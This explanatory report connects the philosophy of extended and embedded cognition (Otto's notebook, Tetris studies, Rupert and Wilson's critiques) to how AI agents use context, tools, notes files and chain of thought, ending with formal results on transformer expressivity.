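# Cognitive Off-loading in AI Agents: External Tools, Memory and Scratchpads, and Where an Agent's Reasoning Resides

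## What is cognitive off-loading, and which parts of an AI agent does it concern?

Cognitive off-loading is the use of something outside the thinker to hold or transform information, so that the thinker has less to do internally. Long multiplication on paper is a standard example. Few people can multiply 343 by 822 in their heads, but most people who learned the method at school can do it with a pencil, because each step is small. They start by multiplying two by three, writing 6 in the right-hand column, and moving one digit to the left. The finished rows are 686, 6,860 and 274,400, which add up to 281,946. The person still has to remember the times tables and the rules about where to write, but the paper stores the finished rows, which they would otherwise forget while working out the next one.

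The example comes from *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. They were building early neural networks, forerunners of today's language models. Such a network settles on an interpretation of a pattern all at once and has no obvious way to work through a procedure in order, so they needed to explain how people do arithmetic or logic if brains work similarly. They proposed that people turn a hard problem into a series of easy ones by repeatedly writing something down, looking at it, and letting what they see prompt the next mark. On this account, people do much of their mental arithmetic by imagining that they are working on paper. They called these ideas highly speculative and offered no experiment on human reasoners to support them.

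Psychologists now use the term a little more narrowly. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, uses it for physical actions that change what a task demands of the mind, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. The definition also fits AI agents if the word "physical" is dropped, since software has no body. A related term, epistemic action, means an action that makes a mental task easier rather than one that brings about a result someone wants for itself. Writing down the 6 is an epistemic action because nobody wants the written 6 for itself.

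### Off-loading and extended cognition

Rumelhart and colleagues went on to call the external environment "a key extension to our mind". This could mean that the paper someone uses to do a sum helps the mind a great deal, or that it is part of the mind until the sum is done.

Embodied cognition is the study of how the body and its surroundings shape thought. In 2002 the psychologist Margaret Wilson separated six claims that writers on the subject had tended to present as one. The claims are that cognition is situated in a real environment, that it works under time pressure, that we off-load cognitive work onto the environment, that the environment is part of the cognitive system, that cognition is for action, and that even thinking detached from the surroundings draws on mechanisms of the body.

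Claims 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for AI agents. Claim 3 is that attention and working memory are limited, so people let the environment hold or even manipulate information for them and retrieve it when they need it. Claim 4 is that information flows between mind and world so densely and continuously that the mind alone is the wrong unit to study. Philosophers usually express this stronger idea as extended cognition, the claim that some outside resources are parts of a cognitive process and not only aids to it. Its rival, embedded cognition, is the claim that cognition stays inside the thinker but depends heavily on outside resources.

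Someone can accept claim 3 and reject claim 4 without contradiction. The multiplication fails without the paper, but people who accept claim 4 and people who reject it both predict that, so the failure cannot decide between them. A diver depends on an air tank, but nobody counts the tank among the diver's organs. Moving from "the multiplication depends on the paper" to "the paper is part of the thinking" requires a further premise about what makes something a part. Defenders of extended cognition try to supply one, most famously with the case of Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook. Wilson largely accepted claim 3 but found claim 4 deeply problematic.

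People who build AI agents have begun to borrow this vocabulary, and some of them keep the two claims apart. In their review of agent design, *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) take a practical lesson from the literature on extended cognition (claim 3) but decline to commit to "its stronger ontological claims" (claim 4). The lesson is that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance.

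### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model (LLM). Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and using the model does not change them.

Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which is about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes them as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A *forward pass* is one run of the input through the model's layers, and it produces one token of output. To get a sentence, the software adds the new token to the input and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. Each pass also produces intermediate numbers inside the layers, called activations. The software may keep some of these for speed, but it could always recompute them from the same text and weights.

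The *context window* is the text a model can take as input at one time. It has a fixed maximum size, and the tokens the model reads and writes both count towards it. The model retains nothing between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. If a second question depends on the first, the new prompt has to include the first question and its answer. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the surrounding software resends the earlier turns, out of the user's sight.

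A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers or acts. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the technique grew partly out of earlier work under the name *scratchpad*, which can now mean any place where an agent writes intermediate results to read again during a task. A chain of thought is hard to classify as internal or external because the model produces it, but each token then becomes input like any other text. Rumelhart and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in people who talk themselves through a problem aloud, and wrote that when the thinker makes the external representation, the distinction between external and internal is subtle at best. It is safest to treat the context, which holds this text, as separate from both the weights and the world outside the model.

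A model by itself can only emit tokens. To run a program or open a file, it writes a *tool call*, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Software called the *harness* carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt. The harness also runs the model in a loop, supplies the context and enforces permissions. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. *Schemata and Sequential Thought* describes a simple precursor of this arrangement, a network of 67 units that plays noughts and crosses. Given a board, the network settles on a move, the opponent replies, and the new board becomes the network's next input. The board records the state of the game, so the network can play a whole game without any internal record of the sequence.

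The last part is the *memory store*, which is a set of files or a database outside the model. It persists between sessions, and the agent can search it. The simplest version is a text file of notes. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that write to such a file as they work and read it later.

Engineers disagree about what the word "agent" covers. For van Duijn and colleagues, an agent is the model plus the harness, while Bolin often uses "agent" for the harness alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides a system into the "brain" (Claude and its harness), the "hands" (the tools and the sealed-off environment where code runs), and the session (a log of everything that has happened). "Brain" is an engineering label there, used to mark which parts can fail or change separately. In this report, an agent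 is a model plus its harness, and its files, logs and tools are resources it uses. This definition is a convention, not evidence for or against claim 4.

### A bug report, a notes file and a second day

Suppose the owner of a web shop gives a coding agent a bug report: some discounted orders cost the customer one cent too much.

Before the model receives the report, the harness assembles a prompt. In Codex, according to Bolin, the prompt contains general instructions, the list of available tools, a description of what the agent may access, the current folder, and finally the user's message. At this point the weights hold what the model learned in training, such as how programming languages round numbers and what usually causes one-cent errors, but nothing about this shop, whose code is private. The context holds the prompt. The shop's code is on a disk, outside both, and a line of it can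 affect the model's output only after a tool call copies that line into the context.

The model issues a tool call for the pricing file, and the harness adds its contents to the context. The model then writes in its chain of thought that the code rounds each item's price before adding the prices up, which could produce the extra cent. Next, it writes a plan to a file called NOTES.md. The plan is to reproduce the error in a test, move the rounding to the end, run all the tests, and check the tax module. The plan is now both in the context, as the text of the tool call, and on the disk. If the owner edits the file, the context has only the old version until the model reads the file again.

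Next, the harness starts the test program, which runs the shop's code on an ordinary processor without using the model's weights. A few lines of text return to the context, naming two tests that failed. The model could have tried to predict that result by reading the code, but here another machine does the computation. Running the tests is an epistemic action in the full sense, since it changes nothing in the shop and makes the next decision easier. Editing the pricing file, by contrast, makes the actual repair.

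By evening the session is long. Codex sends the entire history with every request, so each tool call lengthens the prompt. Once the prompt passes a set threshold, the harness *compacts* the history, replacing it with a shorter version. According to Anthropic, when its coding agent, Claude Code, does this, the model writes a summary and continues from that summary plus the five files it opened most recently. Anything the summary omits is no longer in the context, though it may still be on disk. Before the session ends, the model updates NOTES.md to say that the rounding has been moved, one test still fails, and the tax module hasn't been checked.

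In the morning the owner opens a new session. As Anthropic's engineers wrote in a post quoted by the news site VentureBeat, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The model's weights haven't changed since yesterday, and the context holds the standard instructions and a request to carry on. All the details of the job are in the code and in NOTES.md. The model requests the notes, the harness copies them into the context, and the model resumes work at the failing test.

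This routine is standard enough that Anthropic offers it as a product. *Memory tool*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a folder that Claude can read and edit across sessions. Claude is automatically instructed to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends keeping a progress log and a feature checklist, which Claude reads at the start of every session, and ticking off a feature only after testing it end to end. The routine doesn't require the same model each time. A different model or a human programmer could open NOTES.md the next morning and continue the work.

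### What the outside resources hold

Zhou and colleagues classify the components around a model by the burden each takes over. Memory holds state, meaning the current situation. Skills, which are reusable files of instructions, hold procedure. Protocols fix the format in which an agent exchanges messages with tools and other agents, and the harness connects the other three. The table below keeps state and procedure and adds computation, because a calculator or a test run does work that stored text does not.

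| Resource | What it holds | How long it lasts | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working text in the context (chain of thought, tool results) | State | Until the session ends or the harness compacts it | The model; the developer, unless the provider encrypts it | The model adds to it; the harness can cut or replace it |
| Notes file or memory store | State | Across sessions, until someone deletes it | The model, through tool calls; anyone with access to the storage | The model, through tool calls; anyone with access to the storage |
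| Session log | State | Across sessions | The harness; the model, when the harness fetches a part | The harness, by adding entries |
| Instruction and skill files | Procedure | Until someone edits them | The model, once they are in the context; developer and user | Developer and user; the agent, if it has permission |
| Tests, interpreters, calculators | Computation | One call, though the program stays installed | The model receives the output; the developer can often read the program | Whoever maintains them; a coding agent can often edit its own tests |
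| Harness | Procedure | Until the developer updates it | The developer | The developer |

Information stored outside the model can still be unreadable. When OpenAI's servers send Codex a piece of reasoning, it arrives as a short plain-text summary and an encrypted block. Codex must send the block back with its next request, and only the servers can decrypt it. Compaction now also produces an encrypted item, which in Bolin's words "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". With the memory folder, by contrast, Anthropic leaves storage to the developer's application, so Anthropic receives the notes only when they pass through a prompt. In such a set-up, neither the provider, which has the weights, nor the developer, which has the notes, has the whole record by default.

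That makes it harder to know what an AI system can do, or why it did something. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, points out that a model with a calculator will probably do arithmetic more accurately than the same model without one, so the claim "LLMs can do X" is incomplete until the speaker says which system did it. Research so far has mostly studied the bare model. Van Duijn and colleagues tabulated the evidence on five topics, including language understanding, self-knowledge and consciousness. Their table lists no evidence on any of the five about the internal mechanisms of agents at work.

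Engineers face a practical version of this problem. Anthropic once ran the session, the harness and the code environment in one container, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. The company later separated the three components.

The same problem could occur at the web shop. Suppose the first day's notes had read "tax module checked", based on a test that never touched that module, and the error was there all along. The agent would then leave the tax module alone on the second day. Examining the model's weights would not reveal the mistake, because they are the same in every copy of the model. Recording its activations might show signs that the model treated the module as settled, but not that the test had missed it. To discover that, someone would have to compare NOTES.md with the first day's test log.

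## When people off-load thinking, is the environment part of the mind?

The best-known evidence that people act on the world to reduce how much they have to think comes from the video game Tetris. Shapes made of four squares fall down a screen one at a time, and the player moves and rotates them to fill complete rows, which then disappear. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the timing of players' keystrokes and found that players rotated shapes more often than the game seems to need.

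Players turned L-shaped pieces more than they would have needed to if they had first decided where each piece should go and only then moved it there. An L-shaped piece arrives in one of four orientations at random, so deciding first would require 1.5 turns on average. Players occasionally started turning a piece within a tenth of a second of its appearance, when part of it was still hidden above the top of the screen and they could hardly have chosen a place for it.

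Kirsh and Maglio argue that players turn shapes partly to think. To see whether a shape fits a gap, a player can either imagine it turned or turn it and look. A keypress turns the shape in as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Imagining the same turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds, the middle of a range of 800 to 1,200 estimated from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched. Reaction times in such a test also include the time it takes to recognise the shapes and respond, so the keypress probably saves less time than the difference between these figures.

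A turn made for this purpose is an epistemic action. According to Kirsh and Maglio, such an action can reduce the memory a mental computation needs, the number of steps in it, or the chance of error. They contrast it with pragmatic action, which brings someone physically closer to a goal. One turn can do both, so a given keypress is often hard to classify. In their clearest example, seen before about 1% of drops, the player slid the shape to the nearest wall and back. This brought the shape no closer to its place, but counting squares from the wall confirmed that it was above the right column. Players did this more when the shape had further to fall and its column was harder to judge by eye. Intermediate players normally dropped shapes from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 when they had just checked against the wall.

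Kirsh and Maglio also thought that better players do more of this. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found the opposite. They analysed 173 games by 59 people, from beginners to a player who once scored over a million points, and used five rules to count possible epistemic actions, such as sliding a shape to a wall and back. The best players made few of these moves by every rule, though by the two loosest rules the moves became more common among improving beginners before they declined. The counts are rough, because a player who changes her mind halfway makes the same keystrokes as one who is checking a column. Still, the result makes sense, because practice speeds up mental processing, and once imagining a turn is nearly as quick as making one, there is less reason to press the button. Destefano and colleagues do not doubt that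 epistemic actions exist, but their data suggest that people off-load only while it is easier than thinking.

### How far off-loading goes

Margaret Wilson cites the Tetris study as one of the main pieces of evidence for claim 3, that people off-load cognitive work onto the environment. Another is an experiment in which Dana Ballard and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen under time pressure. The participants' eye movements showed that they kept looking back at the pattern, first for a block's colour and later for its position. They could have memorised more at each look, but mostly preferred to leave the information on the screen until they needed it.

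Wilson accepts claim 3 but limits its range. People can cope with a hard task by off-loading, but they also rely on what they have already learned, and sometimes they fail. Much human thought, including planning, reminiscing and daydreaming, happens with nothing relevant in view. Nearly all the experiments also involve spatial problems, and off-loading would be of minor importance if it helped only with those.

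In Wilson's view, using symbols widens the range of off-loading. A Tetris shape stands only for itself, and turning it is already part of solving the problem. The circles in a Venn diagram stand for categories, which have no position in space, and someone can draw them to reach a conclusion about things that are miles away. Wilson calls this symbolic off-loading. Other examples are pencil-and-paper arithmetic and counting on one's fingers.

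She sets aside one large group of cases, in which diaries, reference books and computer files spare people from memorising things. She agrees that this is off-loading, but sees nothing in it that challenges or illuminates existing theories of cognition. The most famous example in the philosophical debate, a notebook full of addresses, belongs to this group.

### From a rotate button to a notebook

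The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, used Tetris to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that things outside the body can be parts of a cognitive process and even of a mind. (They listed themselves as authors in order of how strongly they believed it.)

Clark and Chalmers start with three people who have to judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets. One rotates each shape in her imagination. Another can press a button that rotates the image. The third lives in the future and has a neural implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. Rotating a shape in the imagination is plainly cognitive, and Clark and Chalmers think the implant's rotation is too. The button sets off the same kind of computation as the implant. The obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, but appealing to that assumes the answer, since the question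 is whether the skull matters.

"The Extended Mind" (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a process done outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive when done inside the head. Clark later named this the parity principle. Applying the principle requires some prior idea of what makes a process cognitive, and most of the later argument is about that idea.

The person and the button form what Clark and Chalmers call a coupled system. Each affects the other, and both help to produce the behaviour. Taking the button away lowers performance, as removing part of the brain would. One could object that people carry their minds with them, whereas the button stays with the machine. Clark and Chalmers partly agree, since they see the brain as a portable set of resources worth studying for its own sake. But they argue that portability matters because a resource should be there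 when its owner needs it, and an object outside the body can meet that standard. Even the brain doesn't meet it perfectly, since sleep and drunkenness impair it.

Clark and Chalmers also address beliefs, which a sceptic could insist are all inside the head even if some processing happens outside it. To answer the sceptic, they imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in his notebook and goes there.

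Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Most beliefs are like this, stored and available but not conscious. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had the same belief before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. In their view, this belief and his wish to see the exhibition explain why he walked to 53rd Street.

Clark and Chalmers reject the natural reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address when he looked. They think this adds "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address and then consulted it, and Otto uses his notebook so constantly that the extra step is equally pointless for him. They treat the other differences as shallow. Otto's link to his notebook is slower than Inga's link to her memory, but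 a person with unusually slow recall still has beliefs. Otto has to see the entry, while Inga just remembers, but if Otto and the notebook are one system, then reading is a flow of information within it, and calling it perception assumes that the notebook is outside that system.

They then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street, so he walks there. Since the two men are physically identical, the difference between their notebooks must explain why they go to different places. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the men have different beliefs, and therefore that a belief can lie partly outside the head. A critic can accept all these facts but say that both men start out believing the museum is at whatever address their notebook gives, and form different beliefs only after reading different addresses.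 Nobody disputes that the notebook affects behaviour, but to conclude from this example that it also holds a belief, a reader must already accept the comparison with Inga.

Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
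- When he retrieves something, he automatically endorses it.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are sure of the first three but call the fourth arguable, since people might acquire ordinary beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them. Their thesis is about stored beliefs and unconscious processing, and they do not claim that consciousness extends beyond the head.

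### Coupling and content

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole argument rests on a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they sum it up in a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Similarly, a nerve that makes a muscle contract is closely coupled to the muscle but is not part of it.

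The inference is certainly invalid, since someone can depend on an air tank without the tank being one of their organs. It is less clear whether Clark and Chalmers make this inference. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark says that a notebook on its own is not a cognitive system, but neither is a single neuron. The notebook counts because of the role it plays in the larger system it forms with Otto. On this reading, the extra premise is that playing the right role makes something a part, and the coupling only describes how the notebook comes to play that role. In a further reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding, along with a couple of real disagreements.

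One of those is about what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled theory of this. They propose, first in *The bounds of cognition* (2001), that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve *nonderived content*. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers follow a convention, so their content is derived. On this view, Inga's memory of 53rd Street needs no convention to mean what it does.

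Clark doubts that the distinction is this clean, but argues that it wouldn't matter if it were. Someone solving a logic problem can imagine a Venn diagram, and the imagined circles are part of her thinking even though the meaning of their overlap is a convention. Clark also describes Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. Those pictures would surely count as part of the Martians' memory, even though the words' meanings are conventional.

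Adams and Aizawa reply that Clark has confused circles on paper with a mental image of them. Nobody would have such an image without the convention, but this historical dependence doesn't show that the convention gives the image its meaning. Nobody would have mental images of cars if cars hadn't been invented, and it doesn't follow that a convention gives those images their meaning. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because people can point to the flag, but it can't agree on what some group of neurons will mean because people have no way to pick the neurons out.

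This is a good answer about mental images, but it is a weaker objection to the Otto example than it appears. Adams and Aizawa concede that they don't know how far each state in a cognitive process must have nonderived content. They insist only that a process with none is not cognitive. That rules out a notebook in a drawer. But when Otto reads the entry and sets off, there is nonderived content in his brain, so the process as a whole meets their condition. To exclude the notebook, they would need a stricter rule that every part of the process must have nonderived content, and they say explicitly that they do not hold it.

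### The cheaper explanation

Rupert (2004) raises a different objection in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, the fullest statement of the case for embedded cognition. Rupert grants that people depend a great deal on their surroundings but asks what anyone gains by calling those surroundings part of the mind.

Embedded cognition already changes how psychologists explain behavior. Suppose someone wants to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. On a traditional theory, he might keep a detailed mental model of the room and search it for an object that matches his friend's description. On an embedded theory, he only needs to know that his friend is the one thing in the room that moves, so he can find her with a glance. The room is an important part of this explanation, but it is not part of his mind. Rupert compares this with the German invasion of Poland,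 which nobody can fully understand without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, even though that economy is not part of the invasion.

Rupert argues that if both theories explain the facts equally well, researchers should choose the one that departs less from what they already accept. That is a reasonable rule for breaking ties, so the case for extended cognition depends on whether it explains anything better. Rupert gives two arguments that it explains some things worse.

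The first concerns telephone numbers. In 2004 almost anyone could call directory assistance, get a number easily and trust the answer. Clark and Chalmers's first three conditions therefore imply that everyone with a phone already had a belief about the phone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. The fourth condition avoids this result, because nobody has consciously endorsed all those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside the organism. If outside things count as part of the mind only after something inside has approved them, then the boundary of the organism matters, and it seems more natural to say that the person is using a notebook.

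Clark and Chalmers can accept that the inside is special and still hold that the mind has outside parts. Rupert grants that this is consistent, but it leaves them little reason to prefer their description to his. The version of the conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, which omits past endorsement and has only three, does not help much. Clark uses them to exclude Google on a mobile phone, arguing that people do not automatically trust what they find there. But people did trust directory assistance about phone numbers, so Rupert's example still stands.

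His second argument is about how memory behaves. In one type of experiment, people memorise a list of married couples, then learn a new set of pairs after hearing that all the couples have divorced and remarried. They learn the new pairs more slowly because the old ones interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. If they wrote both lists in a notebook instead, the second would take no longer to write than the first, and the old pairs would not interfere when they looked up the new ones.

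The generation effect is a similar case. People who make up their own sentence to connect "cow" and "ball" later remember the pair better than people who only read "The cow chased the ball". If they can consult the notebook, it should make no difference who composed the sentence. Rupert predicts these notebook results without having run the experiments, but it is hard to see how they could turn out otherwise. He concludes that human memory and written records belong to different scientific kinds, and that a category broad enough to contain both would tell psychologists almost nothing about either.

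This also lets him answer the objection that he adds an unnecessary step. If Otto keeps the list of couples in his notebook and another person memorises it, they will make different mistakes and take different amounts of time. Otto's look-up step explains the difference, so it is worth including in the explanation.

Clark agrees that notebooks and brains work differently. Notebook entries do not shift and merge on their own, as memories do. But he and Chalmers claimed only that a stored entry guides reasoning and action in roughly the way a stored belief does. Requiring identical processes would wrongly deny beliefs to an alien whose recall was slightly faster than ours and free of interference. Clark also suspects that the processes inside the head differ from one another. The brain seems to use one kind of visual processing for conscious seeing and quite another for guiding the hand, yet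 nobody concludes that only one of them belongs to the mind.

The two sides disagree about how similar two things must be to count as the same sort of thing, and Clark admits that he cannot take the argument further with people whose intuitions differ from his. But they disagree partly because they want to explain different things. We can explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street just by knowing that he had the address and trusted it. But to predict how long he will take to learn a list, or which entries he will get wrong, we need to know whether he is using his brain or his notebook. Rupert's argument is stronger for questions of this second kind, which most of experimental psychology is about.

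### What if someone tampers with the notebook?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a more practical worry, to which Clark replies at length. Information inside the body passes between parts that evolved to cooperate, but notebooks, signs and sounds are in a shared space where other people and animals may have reasons to deceive. A sensible creature is suspicious of what comes from that space, and Sterelny takes this as a reason to keep perception, and anything that arrives through it, separate from memory.

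Clark responds that people often don't bother to be suspicious. Stage magicians succeed because audiences assume that a scene they have just looked at will stay the same. Clark argues that when someone trusts an outside channel without checking it in this way, it works as an internal one does. If Otto came to suspect that somebody was altering his notebook and began to check each entry, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

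On this account, the boundary of the mind depends on how much a person trusts a resource, whether or not that trust is wise. Suppose a stranger forges an entry in Otto's notebook and he doesn't notice. Otto has a new false belief even before he reads the entry if we apply the three conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, but not if we apply the original four, because he never endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers list this among the puzzles they don't answer categorically. The case is less puzzling on Rupert's view, where Otto has an unreliable notebook and will acquire a false belief when he reads it, though he will walk to the same place on any of these views.

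### Different from the brain, and useful for that reason

Outside resources are valuable largely because they do things that brains do badly. A written list stays the same for years, other people can read it, and its author can cut it up and rearrange it. Some later defenders of extended cognition therefore think it is a mistake to look for ways in which a notebook resembles a memory, as the parity principle encourages people to do. John Sutton made this case in a chapter of *The Extended Mind* (2010), edited by Richard Menary, arguing that the parts of an extended system need not imitate one another and may contribute precisely because they are different. Philosophers usually call this the complementarity view.

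Clark and Chalmers already described language as a complement to people's inner states, not a mirror of them, and suggested that a child's brain develops in ways that fit the tools the child grows up with. Menary's version, which he calls cognitive integration, emphasizes the skills people spend years learning, such as writing, calculating and drawing diagrams according to shared rules. Someone doing long multiplication does part of the work by manipulating symbols on the page, whereas Otto consults his notebook for stored information.

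Much of Rupert's evidence about memory does not count against the complementarity view. The view does not require a notebook to behave like a brain, so the absence of negative transfer is not a problem, and may even be the reason for keeping a notebook. But Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of the mind because its role resembles that of biological memory. Anyone who drops that reason needs another, because plenty of things complement people without being parts of them. An air tank, for example, does something that lungs cannot do, but it is not part of the diver. Menary's answer is that the inner and outer steps combine into a single activity that neither could complete alone, under rules that govern both. This is an attractive description of long multiplication, but a defender of embedded cognition can accept all of it and still say that the thinker is skilfully using a page.

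### A ship's navigation team

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who trained as an anthropologist, studied thinking in a team rather than in one person. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how a team on a large US Navy ship keeps track of its position near land. Some sailors sight landmarks and report their bearings. Another writes the bearings in a log, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross where the ship was. The team works out the position without any one sailor doing the whole calculation.

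Hutchins treated the team and its instruments as one cognitive system. Rupert reports that he attributed remembering, perceiving and even biased judgement to the group as a whole, and held that the group could be in a cognitive state that none of its members was in. He drew the system's boundaries where the heavy flow of information between people, charts and instruments drops off, so the edge of a person's body has no special status.

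Studying this unit can reveal errors that a study of one sailor's memory might miss. For example, the ship's position may come out wrong because one person misheard a number from another. Much of the computation also happens in speech and on paper, so Hutchins could observe it directly, an advantage psychologists seldom have.

Saying that the group has a mind is a further claim. Rupert doesn't rule this out, but he thinks people get confused when they ask whether groups have mental states, and he prefers to start with individuals. Hutchins's explanations of how the team succeeds or fails would hold even if the group had no mind, because the sailors, the log and the chart would still carry out a calculation together.

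### Wilson's case against claim 4

Wilson objects to the idea behind choices like Hutchins's, that mind and environment are so closely connected that scientists must study them as one system. She concedes that the causes of what people do are obviously spread across their minds and their surroundings. But she argues that the object of study need not be spread out too, because science aims at general principles rather than a list of everything that contributed to a particular event. Chemists had long watched hydrogen react with other substances, but they understood it only once they knew the structure of the hydrogen atom, a small system considered on its own. They could then predict how it would behave in new surroundings.

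She then asks what a system is. Its elements must affect one another, as a car's spark plugs and pistons do, but not everything that affects a system belongs to it. Biologists do not usually count the sun as part of the ecological system formed by a region's plants and animals, although everything there would die without sunlight. For an astronomer studying the earth's motion, the sun is certainly part of the system. Where to draw the line depends partly on what someone wants to find out. Scientists routinely work with open systems like these, and a mind that constantly exchanges information with the world can be one of them.

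Her main argument depends on how long systems last. A *facultative* system forms for an occasion and then breaks up. An *obligate* system is more or less permanent, at least relative to the lifetime of its parts. The mind alone is obligate because its perception, attention and working memory keep the same roles from one day to the next. A system that includes the surroundings is facultative because it changes whenever the person walks into another room or picks up a different object. Someone who does a sum on paper, plays Tetris and then cooks dinner would belong to three such systems in an evening. Wilson doubts that science will find deep regularities in such short-lived systems, though she doesn't rule it out.

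She rejects only the strong version of claim 4, on which a cognitive system can never be just an individual mind. She does not object to also studying minds together with their surroundings, but thinks this would add a topic to cognitive science rather than overturn it. Clark and Chalmers could agree with most of this, since they also think the brain is worth studying for its own sake.

Her distinction counts heavily against the rotate button, which is part of a player's thinking only while the game lasts, and against the paper used in a long multiplication. The case for Otto's notebook is stronger. He carries it everywhere, uses it for the same purpose every day and would be lost without it, so he and the notebook come close to being an obligate system. The navigation team is in between. Sailors come and go, but the jobs of sighting, recording and plotting stay the same, and by Wilson's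 definition a system gets its identity from the relations among its elements.

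## What does an AI agent gain by working outside its weights?

Both sides of the argument about Otto agree that his notebook helps him. Written steps, files and tools also help language models, and researchers can measure how much they help, or sometimes prove that they do. A model can complete longer chains of reasoning by writing out intermediate steps than it can in one forward pass. An agent can find an item in a well-organised store without reading everything, and it can use tools to get exact answers and facts newer than its training data.

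### Longer chains of reasoning

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer processes all the input tokens at once, using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so a calculation in which each step depends on the one before can need more layers than the model has.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the second. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 4, then to 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends in position 3. One way to find the ball is to follow it one swap at a time. A network could take fewer steps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This would handle 1,000 swaps in ten rounds, but the number of rounds would still grow with the length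 of the list.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked what a transformer can compute if it may write t(n) tokens before it answers, where n is the length of the input.

Earlier work had shown that a transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, places essentially all known results for this case there. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that can take majority votes, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially in n. Under a standard conjecture, TC⁰ leaves out some problems that can be solved by a finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. A finite-state machine can play the cup game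 using one state for each position of the ball, and a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that the game is among the hardest problems such machines can solve. So if the conjecture is right, no transformer can play the game correctly at every length without writing anything down.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for any finite-state machine, there is a transformer that can reach the same accept-or-reject answer on an input of length n by writing n + 1 tokens. For example, to decide whether a ball ends in position 3 after four swaps, the model reads the swaps, writes the ball's position after each one (4, 1, 1 and 3), and then writes a fifth token meaning yes.

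Each of these tokens takes one forward pass, which computes one small step. The model takes the last position written, fetches the next swap from the input, and looks up the new position in a table stored in the weights. Fetching the right swap is the hard part, because the model has to count the positions it has written and match that count to a place in the input. Attention computes averages, so it yields fractions such as 1/7 where the model needs whole numbers, and fractions with different denominators are awkward to compare. The proof solves this by turning a pair of numbers (x, y) into the list (x, y, −x, −y) and scaling it to length 1. The result depends only on the ratio of x to y, so 3/7 paired with 1/7 gives the same list as 3 paired with 1, and the model can check whether two counts are equal.

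The same technique lets a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. It cannot erase anything, so each token records a change: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a position on the tape, the model looks up the latest change made there. A transformer that writes t(n) tokens for an input of length n can therefore do whatever a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps, if t(n) is at most polynomial in n.

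Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a limit in the other direction. A Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about n² + t(n)² steps, because each new token may draw on all the earlier ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the two results together are:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(n² + t(n)²)

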